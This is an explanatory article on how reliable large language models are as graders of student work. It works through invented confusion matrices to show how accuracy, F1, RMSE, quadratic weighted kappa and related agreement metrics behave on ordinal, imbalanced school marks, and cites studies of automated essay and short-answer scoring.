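# How reliable are large language models as graders in education? Accuracy, F1 and RMSE on ordinal, imbalanced scores

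## What an LLM grader does, and why school marks are ordered and unevenly spread

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. An LLM grader takes a piece of student work and a marking guide and returns a score, usually with a short explanation. Researchers have worked on automated essay scoring since the 1960s, but their early programs relied on surface features such as word counts, and many later ones had to be trained on hundreds of human-marked scripts. An LLM can start grading without any marked scripts, using the same guide that a school gives its human markers.

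Establishing whether the resulting scores are reliable is harder than it looks. School marks usually follow a short ordered scale, and on many tasks most students' marks fall on one or two of its levels. A grader that gives every student the most common mark can therefore agree with the teacher most of the time without reading the work.

### From question to score

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen 2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, on school science answers. It includes an example of what such a model receives. The question is what mitochondria do. The reference answer is that they generate most of the cell's ATP, a source of chemical energy. The student wrote "the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell".

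Software combines all this into one block of text, the prompt. The prompt starts with a line giving the model the role of an expert grader, followed by the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. It ends with an instruction to pick one of five labels (correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant, outside the domain), give its number and briefly justify the choice. The software then extracts the number from the reply.

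This answer is harder to mark because the student has the gist but doesn't mention ATP. A generous marker would call it correct and a strict one incomplete. Deng and colleagues found that the model's most common error was marking partially correct answers as correct, or correct answers as partially correct.

In this set-up, the model generates the score as text. Zhang, Su and Liu (2026) argue in *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* that the score therefore changes with the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how the model picks its next word, neither of which has anything to do with the student. They instead measure the model's preference for each permitted score directly, without generating text, and take the score with the strongest preference.

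It also matters whether the model gives its score before or after its reasons. Deng and colleagues ask for the score first. Because a model produces text from left to right, the written reasons cannot have influenced that score unless the model also reasons out of sight before replying. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, asked for reasoning first and then a score from 0 to 3 for essays from Estonian trial exams. They also submitted each essay nine times, once for each category of the marking guide (argumentation, punctuation and so on), so that the judgement on one category could not influence the next. The extra calls seem worth the money, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay scoring, reports that a shared overall impression affects sub-scores from a single call,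 and that separate calls halved this effect in its test.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A rubric is a marking guide that describes each score level in words. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the rubric and the student's work but no marked examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few pieces of work with their correct scores. Neither method changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the model's internal weights, or a small add-on set of them, so that its output better matches the scores people gave to a collection of marked work.

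In *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025) tested all of these methods on 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. For the zero-shot runs, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a role (a calibrated educational scorer), definitions of five proficiency levels, and the rubric for one skill at a time. For the few-shot runs, they added sample essays for each level and left those essays out of the test. For fine-tuning, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on 70% of the essays, used another 10% to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The test essays must be kept separate because a model can do very well on work whose marks it has already seen.

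Fine-tuning requires many marked answers. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), a study of biology answers, the fine-tuned model learned from 669 marked answers, while each few-shot prompt contained ten. Some of what a fine-tuned model learns applies only to the questions it was trained on. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on *ALICE*, a collection of 16,572 German school answers, mostly in science. The models performed worse on questions left out of training than on new answers to familiar questions. Fine-tuning can therefore suit an exam board that reuses a question for years, but probably not a teacher who writes a new quiz every week.

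### Ordered, but not measured

Deng and colleagues' five labels have no order. "Contradictory" is not one step below "correct", and the team regards correlation as an invalid measure for them. Most school marks are ordinal, meaning that they run from worse to better. On a scale from 0 to 3, a grader that gives 2 to work worth 3 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives 0. Any measure that counts both marks simply as wrong ignores this difference.

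Marks can't be treated like centimetres, because the steps between them may differ in size. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical guide from the UK AI Security Institute, compares a ten-point rubric with a temperature scale. Every degree is the same size, but on the rubric the move from 5 to 6 may cross a fundamental threshold, while the move from 9 to 10 may be a refinement. The guide's statistical model assumes a hidden, continuous quality, which is divided into marks by cutpoints that need not be evenly spaced. In its simulated example, the range of quality that earns a 7 is more than twice as wide as the range that earns a 2 (1.82 units against 0.82).

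The steps between levels in a rubric can be unequal. In Peczuh and colleagues' rubric for synthesizing sources, an essay at the lowest level cites no source, and an essay at the next level cites one. Above that, students have to work with several. Moving up one level can therefore mean adding a single citation or learning to synthesize.

Adjacent levels also tend to overlap. Sun and colleagues note that a lower level may require a student to do X or Y, and the next one X and Y, so a strong answer fits both descriptions although only one score is right. Mistakes by both people and models are therefore likely to be near misses.

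According to the literature review in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, most studies of markers treat scores as categories or ordered levels, but some treat them as continuous numbers. Averaging two marks, or reporting an average error of half a mark, assumes that the steps between marks are equal. This assumption is workable as long as nobody concludes that half a mark has the same effect on every student.

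### Why marks pile up

Class imbalance means that a few score levels hold most of the student work, and it can be severe. The essay collection in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) has 9,021 essays at score 3 and 200 at score 6. In Peczuh and colleagues' set, 363 of 500 essays received the middle score for evaluating evidence, and two received the top score.

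Some of this imbalance comes from how well the rubric suits the students. Peczuh and colleagues adapted a rubric designed for high-school students and applied it to essays by children as young as sixth graders. Depending on the skill, from under 1% to about 4% of essays reached the top level.

The questions also affect how marks are spread. Hughes and Shaw (2016), in *Why do so few candidates score 4 out of 8 on this question?*, examined the marks of 8,144 candidates in an international history exam for 16-year-olds. On the opening part of each question, which markers described as easier, 51% of answers earned 4 or 5 out of 5. On the hardest part, 2% earned the full 8, and marks dipped in the middle, with 15% of answers getting 3, 9% getting 4 and 23% getting 5. Answers got a 4 for explaining one side of an argument. Markers said that schools train candidates to mention both sides, so even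 lopsided answers tended to score above 4.

Markers' habits also affect how marks are spread. Hughes and Shaw cite earlier work on English exams in which markers under-used the marks at either end of a band. *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* describes examiners who preferred average or good ratings to the low end of the scale. This habit is usually called central tendency. It means that the cluster of marks in the middle reflects both the students and the people marking them, and the marks alone are not enough to work out how much is due to each.

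LLM graders can give middle scores even more often than human graders do. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), human graders put 54.3% of 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test in the middle of three bands, while Google's open-weight model Gemma put 60.1% there. Prompting can counter this to some extent. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of 101 exams, found that few-shot prompting got Llama 3.3 to use the full range of grades, whereas an earlier set-up had produced too little variety.

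### Where the reference score comes from

Researchers check an LLM grader by comparing its marks with human marks, called reference scores. A reference score is often only one person's opinion. Peczuh and colleagues' coders trained together and checked their agreement on a shared batch of essays, but then each marked a separate pile alone.

Two markers are better than one, but their marks have to be combined when they differ. Karjus and colleagues take the average. Estonia's live upper-secondary exam also uses the average, unless the two marks are more than 30% apart, in which case a third marker grades the essay. This happened to 8.5% of 7,672 essays in 2024. Averaging can make some error unavoidable. If the markers give 1 and 2, the reference is 1.5, and an LLM that can return only whole numbers will be at least half a mark off.

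English exam boards have more elaborate arrangements, which Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira describe in *Marking consistency metrics* for the exam regulator Ofqual. Senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for a sample of answers, and the boards add these answers to examiners' queues without telling them. For longer answers, some boards use two examiners who do not see each other's marks. One method awards the higher mark if the two are close enough, and another always awards the senior examiner's mark. Rhead and colleagues note that a definitive mark can be wrong, especially where most examiners choose a different one, and that some answers have more than one legitimate mark.

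### The constant grader

Suppose a teacher has marked 100 scripts from 0 to 3, with 10 at score 0, 70 at score 1, 15 at score 2 and 5 at score 3. An LLM grader then marks the same scripts. A confusion matrix shows the results in a grid, with the teacher's reference scores down the side and the LLM's scores across the top. The LLM's scores here are invented for illustration.

| Reference score | LLM gives 0 | LLM gives 1 | LLM gives 2 | LLM gives 3 | Scripts |
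|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 48 | 13 | 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 66 matches. The LLM marked the 20 scripts above it too generously and the 14 below it too harshly. Only one script is two levels out.

A grader that gives every script a 1 matches the teacher on 70 scripts, four more than the LLM. This is the majority-class baseline, which gives every piece of work the most common score. Any grader that gives all work the same score is called a constant grader, and one that always gave 2 would match only 15 scripts. The majority-class baseline gets all 30 students outside the most common level wrong, while the LLM gets 18 of them right, but the share of exact matches doesn't reflect this difference. A constant grader also did well in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*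 (2025), where a baseline that always predicted the average grade had a lower average error than most of the more sophisticated systems in the comparison.

### Reliability and validity

Marking is reliable if the same work gets the same mark no matter who marks it or when, and valid if the mark reflects what the task was supposed to assess. A grader that gives every script a 1 is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

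It is easy to mistake an LLM grader's consistency for accuracy, because running one ten times and averaging the results is cheap. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that such averaging makes a score more stable but no more accurate. The same audit found pairs of models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation depends on whether a grader puts essays in the right order, which a harsh marker can do as well as a lenient one.

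Agreement with a human mark is the usual evidence for validity, but it is weak evidence on its own. The 66 matches in the grid mean little unless they are compared with the constant grader's 70. They also need to be compared with the agreement between two teachers marking the same scripts independently, who might match on 90 of them or on 60. Human agreement varies greatly with what is being assessed. In Peczuh and colleagues' final check on ten essays, four trained coders agreed perfectly about the use of multiple sources. Their agreement on whether students relied on facts or opinions fell below the study's threshold, partly because they had not seen the texts the students were writing about. An LLM that differs from the human mark equally often on both skills has done badly on the first but may be no worse than another person on the second.

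## Theory: what accuracy, F1, RMSE and kappa each reward

Reading a confusion matrix for every exam question is tedious, so researchers reduce each matrix to a single number. They have at least ten metrics for doing this, and which of two graders looks better can depend on the metric.

Applying every metric to the same graders shows what each one rewards. In this example, three invented graders mark the 100 scripts from the earlier example. Grader A is the constant grader, which gives every script a 1. Grader B reads the work and makes many mistakes, but is never more than one level off. Grader C gets as many scripts right at each level as B, but its mistakes are much larger.

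| Teacher's score | Scripts | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | C gives 0 | C gives 1 | C gives 2 | C gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 70 | 5 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 11 | 53 | 30 | 6 | 16 | 45 | 9 | 30 |

Most teachers would pick B. C gives top marks to 4 of the 10 worst scripts and a 0 to one of the 5 best. Whether C is better or worse than A is debatable, since A does no work and C does some harm. But a metric that ranks either above B is a poor guide to which grader a school should use.

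Below, h is the human mark on a script, m is the LLM's mark, n is the number of scripts and K is the number of levels.

### Exact and near matches

Accuracy, also called exact agreement, is the share of scripts where the two marks are the same:

accuracy = (scripts with m = h) / n

Grader A has an accuracy of 0.70, while B and C both have 0.64 (6 + 45 + 9 + 4 = 64 matches). Accuracy therefore ranks A first, even though A doesn't read the scripts, and ranks B and C equally. It doesn't depend on the size or direction of a mistake, and each level counts in proportion to the number of scripts it holds.

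Adjacent agreement is more forgiving:

adjacent agreement = (scripts where m and h differ by at most 1) / n

B now gets 1.00, C gets 0.71 and A gets 0.95. This separates B from C, but A's result is far too high. A always gives a 1, which on a four-level scale is within one level of everything except a 3, and only five scripts are worth a 3. The measure makes more sense on a 20-point scale, where one point is a small miss. It also ignores how far a score falls outside the cut-off, so a miss by two levels counts the same as a miss by ten.

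### Precision, recall and F1

The next group of metrics is calculated one level at a time. For level k, a script is a hit if both the teacher and the LLM gave it k.

recall = hits / (scripts to which the teacher gave k)

precision = hits / (scripts to which the LLM gave k)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The teacher gave 15 scripts a 2, B gave 30 scripts a 2, and 9 scripts got a 2 from both. B's recall at level 2 is 9/15 = 0.60, its precision is 9/30 = 0.30, and its F1 is 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a grader can't get a good F1 at level 2 by giving 2s freely, because its precision would be too low. Most of machine learning uses the same formulas, including *ASMIL* (2026), a paper on software that reads images of tissue samples.

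Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the K per-level F1 scores, while weighted F1 weights each level's score by its share of the scripts.

| Level | Scripts | F1 for A | F1 for B | F1 for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Weighted F1 | | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

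Macro F1 reverses the ranking that accuracy gave. A does very well on level 1 but scores zero on the other three levels, and macro F1 weights all four equally. This equal weighting is the main reason to use macro F1 on imbalanced marks.

Weighted F1 ranks C first, which is harder to accept. All of C's mistakes are scripts it wrongly marked 0 or 3. Every 1 or 2 it gives matches the teacher's mark, so its precision is perfect at those two levels, which hold 85% of the scripts. Only 4 of the 30 scripts C marked 3 deserved it, but level 3 has a weight of just 5%. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026), which grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, reports both macro and weighted F1 to deal with imbalance. Reporting both is sensible, and weighted F1 alone would be a bad choice for school marks because it mostly reflects performance at the most common level.

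Balanced accuracy is simpler, since it drops precision and averages recall over the levels:

balanced accuracy = (recall at level 0 + recall at level 1 + ...) / K

A gets 0.25. Any constant grader gets exactly 1/K because its recall is 1 at one level and 0 at the others, which makes the number easy to interpret. B and C tie at 0.66 because recall depends only on how many scripts at each level were graded correctly, not on which levels the wrong ones were assigned to.

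The F1 metrics ignore how far a predicted score is from the true score. C has a lower macro F1 than B only because its large errors happen to be concentrated in the smallest level. These metrics also don't show whether a grader is lenient or harsh, because relabeling the levels in any order leaves every value unchanged.

### Two weaknesses of macro F1

Macro F1 weights every level equally, so the few students at a rare level can have a large effect on it. If B had given a 2 instead of a 3 to two more of the top scripts, accuracy would fall from 0.64 to 0.62, and macro F1 would fall from 0.61 to 0.53. If B had made the same two errors on scripts worth a 1, accuracy would again be 0.62, but macro F1 would fall only to 0.60.

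B graded four of the five top scripts correctly, so its true success rate on top scripts could be anywhere from about 28% to 99% (a 95% interval). A quarter of macro F1 depends on that estimate. Real collections are often more imbalanced. In Peczuh and colleagues' essays, two out of 500 had the top score for evaluating evidence, and a random test set of 100 would quite likely contain neither. If the grader doesn't give that score either, F1 at that level is zero divided by zero, and the researcher has to decide whether to count it as 0 or leave the level out. On a five-level scale, that decision can change macro F1 by up to 0.2.

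The other weakness of macro F1 is that two formulas share the name. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) calls the formula above "averaged F1". The second, "F1 of averages", is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, each averaged over the levels. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank graders differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) lists several published evaluations that used the second formula.

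The two versions of macro F1 rank graders B and C differently. Averaging each level's F1 gives B 0.61 and C 0.56, while taking the F1 of average precision and average recall gives B 0.62 and C 0.64. In the second version, C's perfect precision at levels 1 and 2 makes up for its very low precision at level 3. In the first, low precision at a level lowers that level's F1, whatever the precision at other levels. If a paper reports "macro F1" without a formula, readers can't tell which version it used.

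### Average error: MAE and RMSE

The metrics so far treat levels as labels. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) treat them as numbers:

MAE = average of |m − h|

RMSE = square root of the average of (m − h)²

A misses 25 scripts by one level and 5 by two, a total of 35 levels, so its MAE is 0.35. B misses 36 scripts by one level each, so its MAE is 0.36, slightly worse than A's. RMSE reverses this order because it squares each error, so a two-level miss counts four times as much as a one-level miss. The squared errors add up to 25 + 20 = 45 for A and 36 for B. Dividing by the 100 scripts and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 0.67 for A and 0.60 for B. C's RMSE is 1.22 because its errors run up to three levels, and a three-level error counts nine times.

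RMSE ranks the graders correctly here, but the gap between a grader that reads the students' work and one that doesn't is only 0.07. A constant grader could get even closer if fractional marks were allowed. Giving every student the teacher's average of 1.15 would lower its RMSE to 0.65, because the mean is the constant that minimizes squared error.

The same thing happens with individual scripts. If a grader has narrowed a script down to either 1 or 3, with equal odds, giving either mark leads to an expected squared error of 2 (0 half the time, 4 the other half). Giving a 2 leads to a squared error of 1 every time, so the grader gets the best RMSE by choosing the one mark that cannot be right. RMSE therefore rewards hedging towards the middle, which disadvantages the students at the top.

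RMSE also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and this assumption can decide the result. Suppose the step from 1 to 2 on this rubric is three times as large as the others, so that the four levels are worth 0, 1, 4 and 5. Most of B's mistakes cross that boundary, so A's RMSE is now 1.50 and B's is 1.51. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) describes the general trade-off. MAE and squared error give credit for being close, but they depend on the numbers attached to the levels, while metrics such as accuracy avoid that dependence by ignoring closeness.

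MAE and RMSE are also dominated by the commonest level. A fix exists for this, which *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), a competition in rating the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, used for its skewed data:

macro MAE = average over levels of (MAE for the scripts at that level)

A's errors by level are 1, 0, 1 and 2, so its macro MAE is 1.00. B's is 0.34 and C's is 0.78. Macro MAE equals plain MAE when every level has the same number of scripts. It accounts for both distance and rare levels, and it is odd that essay-scoring papers don't use it more. Like macro F1, it is weak when a level has only five scripts, and like MAE, it assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

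Bias needs its own number, the average signed error:

bias = average of (m − h)

On average, B is too lenient by 0.16 of a level and C by 0.38, while A is too harsh by 0.15. RMSE includes this bias but doesn't separate it from scatter, because the mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the bias squared. B's mean squared error is 0.334 + 0.026 = 0.36, so nearly all of it is scatter, and lowering all its marks slightly would barely help. Another grader with the same RMSE could be consistently half a level too generous, which would be easy to correct.

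### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) starts from the idea that two markers will agree now and then by luck. Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this, and weighted kappa in 1968 to give partial credit for near misses. The usual definition is

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

where both sums run over every cell of the grid. O is the number of scripts in a cell. E is the number that would land there if the two markers had nothing to do with each other but kept their own habits. The teacher gives a 1 to 70 scripts and B to 53, so E for that cell is 70 × 53 / 100 = 37.1. The weight w for a cell is (i − j)² / (K − 1)², where i and j are the two marks. It is 0 on the diagonal and 1 in the far corners.

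The grid of expected counts makes kappa hard to interpret. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) showed that the grids are unnecessary. The derivation takes three steps.

Every weight in the numerator and denominator of quadratic weighted kappa contains the factor (K − 1)², where K is the number of score levels, so the factor cancels. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), using N for K, prints the weight with N + 1 instead of the usual N − 1, but this doesn't change the kappa.

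Second, the numerator is now the sum of (m − h)² over all scripts. Dividing it by n gives the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of RMSE.

Third, the bottom sum divided by n is the average squared difference between a human mark and an LLM mark picked at random from the pile. Multiply out (m − h)² and you get m² − 2mh + h². For unrelated marks, the average of mh is the product of the two means. The average of m² is the variance of m plus its mean squared, and the same goes for h. Putting these together:

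QWK = 1 − MSE / (variance of h + variance of m + (mean of h − mean of m)²)

For grader B, MSE is 0.36. The teacher's marks have a mean of 1.15 and a variance of 0.4275, and B's have a mean of 1.31 and a variance of 0.5539. The squared difference of the means is 0.0256. Adding this to the two variances gives a denominator of 1.007, so QWK is 1 − 0.36/1.007 = 0.64. For C, MSE is 1.48 and the denominator is 0.4275 + 1.1691 + 0.1444 = 1.741, so QWK is 0.15.

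Grader A gives every answer the same mark, so the variance of its marks is 0. The denominator of the QWK fraction then reduces to the variance of the human marks plus the squared difference between the human mean and that constant mark (0.4275 + 0.0225 = 0.45). The MSE of a constant grader equals the same sum, so the fraction is 1 and QWK, which is 1 minus the fraction, is 0. The strongest argument for QWK is that this holds for every constant grader, whichever level it picks and however skewed the marks are.

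The formula also explains how bias affects QWK. Suppose a grader marks every script exactly one level above the teacher, on a scale with a spare level at the top. Its correlation with the teacher would be 1, but its QWK on these scripts would be 0.46. Partly for this reason, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) argue against judging graders by correlation in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*. QWK does drop when a grader is too lenient, but a low QWK can also result from harshness or scatter.

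### QWK depends on the students

The denominator of quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) includes the variance of the human marks, so QWK rises when the students differ more from each other, even if the grader hasn't improved.

Suppose another school sends B a batch with a quarter of the scripts at each level, and B makes the same mistakes at the same rate on each level as before. Accuracy and RMSE hardly change, from 0.64 to 0.66 and from 0.60 to 0.58. But the variance of the teacher's marks rises from 0.43 to 1.25, and QWK rises from 0.64 to 0.85. Testing organisations often require a QWK of at least 0.70, so B would fail at the first school and pass at the second.

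Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, found the same thing by altering a grid from real essays scored 0 to 3. They kept accuracy at 0.66 but moved more of the agreements to score 1, and QWK fell from 0.765 to 0.599. Then they swapped two counts on the diagonal, so that 1,000 agreements moved to the cell that had held 5, and QWK rose to 0.855. These changes follow from the formula, although the paper calls them unpredictable, because agreements at the ends of the scale increase the spread of both markers' scores and agreements near the middle reduce it.

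Their most extreme example has two raters who differ on four scripts out of 1,000, with nearly all the others getting a 9 from both. QWK is only 0.49 because the marks barely vary, so they contain little information about agreement. The two variances add up to about 0.045 and the MSE is 0.023, so the raters disagree about half as much as chance would predict. They did disagree on the few scripts where either gave a mark other than 9.

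### RMSE and QWK prefer different marks

A grader with a lower RMSE does not necessarily have a higher QWK, even though squared error is in the numerator of the QWK formula. Vaughn and Justice proved this for linear models, where the marks with the highest possible QWK are the marks with the lowest possible squared error, stretched away from the mean by a factor of 1/QWK.

Suppose the best predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the teacher's marks, and decimals are allowed. In the running example, the teacher's marks have a standard deviation of 0.65. The predictions with the lowest error have a standard deviation of only 0.39, an RMSE of 0.52 and a QWK of 0.53. Stretching them to match the spread of the teacher's marks worsens the RMSE to 0.58 but improves the QWK to 0.60.

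A system trained on squared error will therefore rarely give very high or very low marks, even though the rubric doesn't require this. Kumar, Mathias and colleagues (2021), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, trained an essay scorer this way and then judged it by QWK. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, instead adjusted the cut-offs between their model's score levels to get the highest QWK. Neither choice is wrong, but a model tuned for QWK has an advantage on that metric over an untuned LLM, and a comparison between the two should mention this.

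### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa handles two markers. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of them. As Doewes and colleagues note, it also works with missing marks and with several kinds of scale. The general formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two marks on the same script. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two marks in the whole pool, regardless of script or marker. If two markers each mark the same 100 scripts, the pool has 200 marks.

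The ordinal version has an unusual way of measuring distance. It counts how many marks in the pool lie between two levels:

distance from c to k = (all marks at levels strictly between c and k) + half of those at c + half of those at k

The pooled marks of the teacher and B are 21 zeros, 123 ones, 45 twos and 11 threes. The distance from 1 to 2 is 61.5 + 22.5 = 84, and the distance from 2 to 3 is 22.5 + 5.5 = 28. Averaging the squared distances gives an observed disagreement of 2,184 and an expected disagreement of 5,056, so alpha is 1 − 2,184/5,056 = 0.57. C gets 0.17, and A gets −0.01. A's alpha is below zero because alpha treats the two markers as interchangeable, so A's different distribution of marks counts as disagreement with the teacher. For the same reason, a lenient or harsh grader gets a lower alpha.

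Ordinal alpha is attractive because it doesn't assume equal steps between marks. However, the size of its steps depends on how many scripts receive each mark. Here, confusing a 2 with a 3 is penalised only a ninth as much as confusing a 1 with a 2, simply because few scripts are at the top. If the top mark decides who wins a scholarship, confusing a 2 with a 3 should carry the larger penalty.

### The results side by side

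| Metric | A | B | C | Distance | Rare levels | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 | no | no | no |
| Adjacent agreement | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.71 | cut-off only | no | no |
| Macro F1 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.56 | no | yes, but unstable | no |
| Weighted F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | no | barely | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.66 | no | yes, but unstable | no |
| MAE | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.70 | yes | no | hidden in the total |
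| RMSE | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.22 | yes, squared | only through large errors | hidden in the total |
| Macro MAE | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.78 | yes | yes, but unstable | hidden in the total |
| QWK | 0 | 0.64 | 0.15 | yes, squared | only through large errors | lowers it, no direction |
| Ordinal alpha | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.17 | yes, by counts | little | lowers it, no direction |
| Signed error | −0.15 | +0.16 | +0.38 | opposite errors cancel | no | yes, with direction |

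Higher is better in most rows, but lower is better for MAE, RMSE and macro MAE, and signed error should be near zero. A is best on accuracy and MAE, and its signed error is closest to zero by a small margin. C is best on weighted F1. B is best or tied for best on every other metric.

### The case for QWK, and the case against

QWK is the usual choice in essay scoring. It was the official metric in a 2012 contest on the data platform Kaggle, whose essays researchers still use. Zhang and colleagues take it as their primary metric, as do Ghazawi and Simpson (2025) in *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?*. Kumar and colleagues defend it most clearly. They point out that giving every essay the most common score can earn an accuracy or F-score of 60% or more, but a kappa of 0. This is true of weighted F1, where A gets 0.58, though macro F1 rewards this strategy less. Kumar and colleagues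 also want a metric that accounts for the order of the scores. QWK does well on both counts, and it ranks B, C and A in an order that a teacher could defend.

*Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) goes further and calls QWK less sensitive to skewed marks than simpler metrics, which is partly right. Skew can't make a constant grader look good under QWK, but it changes every other grader's QWK far more than their accuracy, as B's results at the second school showed.

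Yannakoudakis and Cummins want a metric that stays the same when the spread of marks changes, which kappa does not do. They also give an example in which the system that seems better gets the lower kappa. Of 100 essays, 80 deserve a pass. One system agrees with the human on 40 of the 100 essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while the other agrees on 65 and has a kappa of 0.

Kappa is right in this example, and agreement is misleading. The second system passes 60 of the 80 good essays and 15 of the 20 bad ones, which is 75% of each, so its decisions don't distinguish good essays from bad ones. Its 65% agreement comes from passing most essays when most deserve to pass. The first system is far too harsh, but it never passes a bad essay.

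The objection to comparing QWK across datasets is much stronger. Doewes and colleagues show that QWK depends on how an exam board combines two human marks. When their scoring model had to predict the sum of the two marks instead of the higher one, its QWK on the first essay task rose from 0.720 to 0.784. Unweighted kappa fell from 0.502 to 0.347, and linear weighted kappa, which uses distances without squaring them, stayed at 0.60. They attribute the rise to the longer scale. By the formula above, though, doubling every mark leaves QWK unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both grow fourfold. The more likely reason is that sums preserve differences that are lost when the marks are averaged and rounded, or when only the higher one is kept. A grader with a QWK of 0.78 on one scale is therefore not necessarily better than a grader with 0.72 on another.

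*Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) reports the same QWK, 0.721, for two essay tasks with very different rates of exact agreement. The two sets of marks match exactly 65% of the time on the task scored from 2 to 12, and 29% of the time on the task scored from 2 to 24. QWK's squared weights give a near miss on a long scale almost as much credit as an exact match, so QWK can't be read as roughly the probability, above chance, that two raters agree, which is how the paper describes it.

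Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, find QWK unstable or misleading depending on the dataset's size, imbalance and score range. They favour variants of AC2, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Yannakoudakis and Cummins also prefer the assumptions behind Gwet's approach and those behind the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which assumes that a guessing marker picks each level equally often.

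These alternatives solve the problem of spread by correcting less for chance when marks cluster, but they again reward the constant grader, A. Brennan–Prediger gives A (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60 and B 0.52. Gwet's unweighted coefficient, AC1, gives A 0.67 and B 0.56, and AC2 with squared weights gives A 0.93 and B 0.91. All three coefficients rank A first of the three graders. For marks this uneven, AC2 looks like a worse choice than QWK unless a paper reports the constant grader's result alongside it.

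No agreement metric can show whether the grader is marking the right thing. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) altered up to a quarter of the text in student essays. Scorers with good QWK on ordinary essays mostly left the marks unchanged, while people lowered theirs.

### A small set that covers the gaps

Four results give most of the information needed to judge a grader, and a spreadsheet can compute all of them from the grid. QWK shows whether the grader separates strong work from weak work better than a constant grader would. RMSE, reported next to the RMSE of the best constant grader, gives the typical error in marks. The signed error shows whether the grader is lenient or harsh. The fourth is recall at each level, reported with the number of scripts at that level.

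Recall at each score level is the measure most often missing, and it is worth reporting. If grader B gave a 2 wherever it now gives a 3, accuracy would fall from 0.64 to 0.62, RMSE would rise from 0.60 to 0.62, and QWK would fall from 0.64 to 0.55, while the signed error would improve from +0.16 to +0.10. B would look only slightly worse on these measures. But recall at the top level would fall from 4 out of 5 to 0 out of 5, so the best students could no longer get the mark they earned. Macro F1 would fall from 0.61 to 0.43, but it wouldn't show which level caused the fall.

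Accuracy, F1, RMSE and kappa can't replace the full confusion matrix, which takes up five lines for a four-level scale. Readers can use it to calculate every metric in this section, including any that a paper leaves out.

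## Comparisons with human scores, set against always giving the commonest mark

Studies of LLM graders usually report how often the model matched the human mark, but much less often how well always giving the most common mark would have done. Many do report how many pieces of work received each mark, which is enough to calculate this baseline. For the essays that Peczuh and colleagues marked for critical thinking, comparing the results with the baseline changes which of them look good.
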